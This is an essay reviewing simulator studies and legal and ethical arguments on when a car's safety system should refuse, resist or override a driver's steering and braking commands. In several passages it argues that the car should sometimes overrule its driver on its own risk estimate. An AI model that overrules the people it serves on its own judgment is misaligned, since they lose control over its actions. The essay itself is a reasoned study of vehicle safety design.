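In *Design and Evaluation of Adaptive Collision Avoidance Systems*, Muslim and Itoh tested several ways of refusing a lane change into an occupied lane. Forty people, in four groups of ten, drove in a simulator and each met four hazards while trying to pass slower traffic. One system stiffened the steering wheel with up to 9.6 N m of torque, or about 50 newtons at the rim of a 38-centimetre wheel, which drivers could still overpower. Another disconnected the steering wheel and kept the car in its lane.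 A third, adaptive system took over the steering if the other vehicle was in the blind spot and otherwise stiffened the wheel.

Drivers without assistance collided in 27 of 40 cases. Drivers had 10 collisions when the wheel was stiffened, five with the adaptive system and none when the wheel was disconnected. They trusted the adaptive system more than the one that disconnected the wheel, although the adaptive system was less safe.

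The firm refusal worked because the system could detect all four hazards. In an earlier experiment with 48 drivers, two of the three scenarios included a danger that the systems could not detect. In those two scenarios, disconnecting the driver had no advantage over stiffening the wheel, with 43 collisions in 96 cases against 39.

Practice seems to help. When another 42 people used the adaptive system in weekly sessions, collisions fell from 26 in 168 cases to 8 and then to none. They received training before the second and third sessions, but they also met the same kinds of hazard each time, so some of the improvement may have come from knowing what to expect.

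A partial refusal can go badly. *Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles* (Karakaya, 2024) reports a simulator study in which an automated car began to stop because of an obstacle ahead. For one group of drivers, the car ignored the pedals and strongly resisted steering, but did not disconnect the steering wheel. Nearly two-thirds of the 56 participants intervened, mostly to overtake the obstacle, and blocking the pedals did not significantly change how many did. There were four crashes with approaching traffic, and the group with blocked pedals had more crashes and dangerous situations overall.

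According to Karakaya, drivers intervened mainly because they wanted a different manoeuvre from the one the car had chosen. An effective block would have to include the steering, which requires steer-by-wire. Under the guide-dog model, the car would also offer drivers a safe way to do what they wanted. In line with this, Karakaya concludes from the thesis's four studies that giving drivers information about traffic in the neighbouring lanes can sometimes reduce the risk of a collision.

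*Designing a Guardian Angel* (Maurer, Erbach and colleagues, 2018) examined how a car should explain overriding its driver. Twenty-four people in a simulator pulled out at a junction just as a police car crossed at high speed, and their car braked and steered to avoid it. Half heard beeps, while the others heard a voice explain that the car had overridden them to prevent an accident.

Most participants kept pressing the accelerator while the car was braking. Some of those who heard the voice lifted their foot when it spoke, but then weren't sure whether they could drive again. One insisted he had the situation under control and told the car it was lying. Workload did not differ significantly between beeps and speech.

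Speech had a clearer advantage when the reason for the intervention was less obvious. In another test, the car braked hard and turned because the driver was about to miss a junction. Eight of the 12 people who heard beeps disliked them because they couldn't tell from them what the car was doing, but only two of the 12 who heard the voice were unhappy with it.

The content of the message matters too. *The Effect of Robo-taxi User Experience on User Acceptance* (2020) describes an experiment by Koo and colleagues with 64 people in a simulator with automatic braking. Drivers felt they drove better when they heard why the car was acting than when they heard what it was doing. This suggests that a car refusing to move into an occupied lane should say "car on your left" rather than "lane change cancelled". Mirsky cites other research in which people did better when they could ask for details as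 needed, so a short reason may be enough at first.

After the police-car test, 23 of the 24 participants wanted the safety function in their own car. But when asked more abstractly, only eight were willing to hand over control in critical situations. People may object more to the idea of a car that overrules them than to a particular refusal that prevents a crash. Still, 14 of the participants said they would stop using such technology if it behaved erratically.

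### Who should have the last word

The legal argument for driver control is that whoever is responsible for the car should be able to control it. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers Level 2 cars in many countries, states that the driver remains responsible.

Supporters of refusal can reply that responsibility can move with authority. Mirsky and Stone accept that once a robot can override its handler, its designers become accountable for the consequences. Karakaya notes that UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping at roughly Level 3, already allows the system to block a driver's input that would create an imminent risk of collision. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and responsibility in human–machine systems*, argue that whether the human must have final authority depends on the context.

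Drivers also have a claim to run their own lives, including taking some risks. A car that refuses one movement but still takes them where they want to go interferes very little with that claim. It would interfere much more if it refused everything its designers considered unwise.

When people want a car to intervene also depends on whose driving it is. In *Playing Guardian Angel* (Maurer, Scatturin and Rukzio, 2019), 25 people watched over another driver in a computer game, then said when they would want a car to intervene in their own driving. All but one wanted it to stop them from changing lanes into a car in their blind spot. Only 10 wanted it to intervene if they were tailgating on purpose, but 23 had intervened when the driver in the game did so. Asking drivers what their own cars should refuse may therefore understate what they expect other people's cars to refuse.

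The best argument for the driver is that the car may be missing something. Inagaki (2018), in *機械はヒューマンエラー事故を防止できる？* ("Can Machines Prevent Accidents Caused by Human Error?"), points out that a block the driver cannot override works only if the machine's judgement is never wrong. In his example, a tanker full of petrol brakes suddenly just ahead, and the driver may need to make the lane change that the car has blocked.

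The car should therefore compare the risk of obeying with the risk of refusing. Suppose a collision is 1,000 times as bad as a missed overtake. In ordinary traffic, the car should refuse a lane change if the chance of a collision is above one in 1,000. But if staying behind the tanker means a 90% chance of a collision, a lane change with a 30% chance is better, even though a car that checks only the next lane would refuse it.

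The case for refusal is strongest when the driver's input is a slip. Those who favour the driver can answer that requiring the driver to confirm the command on a control other than the pedal would catch most slips and leave the driver in charge. Confirmation would do much less to stop a drunk driver, but a car that judged the driver's condition would sometimes overrule a sober person.

People outside the car, as in the Katy crash, have not agreed to the risk the driver takes. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) take this into account when they propose which refusals a user may override. The off-road trip and the U-turn in the table are their examples, and the others are added as illustrations.

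| Reason for refusing | Example | Can the user override it? |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | Driving on with an empty battery | No |
| Dangerous to the user | Driving alone along a cliff track | Yes |
| Dangerous to others | Moving into an occupied lane | No |
| Damaging to the machine | Going off-road | In an emergency |
| Illegal, unethical or antisocial | Making an illegal U-turn | Yes |
| Inefficient | Taking a long detour | In an emergency |

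Slavkovik and colleagues propose that the machine must give its reasons, and that a user who overrides it must accept liability. That is sensible for a U-turn on an empty street. But they are inconsistent about the guide dog. They first argue that its handler should not be able to force it into traffic, then that users should be able to accept danger to themselves. One way to reconcile the two is to let users accept only risks they can judge, so a blind handler could not overrule the dog about a car they haven't noticed.

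Most dangerous requests on a road also affect other people, so a firm refusal would cover most of the serious ones. But a mistaken refusal can hurt them too. The car can reduce that risk with graded responses, such as delaying the command or resisting it. A delay lasts a few seconds in ordinary traffic and often removes the conflict, because the other car moves on. Resistance lets the driver overrule the car, but it is hard to decide how strong it should be. In *Lateral Evasive Maneuver with Shared Control Algorithm*, drivers preferred a steering torque of 6 N m or less in emergency swerves, although 12 N m might have prevented more accidents.

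A second confirmation works when the car has already stopped at a blockage, because the driver has time to decide. If the car can clearly detect a vehicle alongside and there is no danger ahead, it should wait, however often the driver confirms. In the tanker example there is no time to ask, because at 100 km/h the car covers 28 metres in the second it might take the driver to press a button. The car would have to allow or block the swerve based on its own estimate of the two risks.
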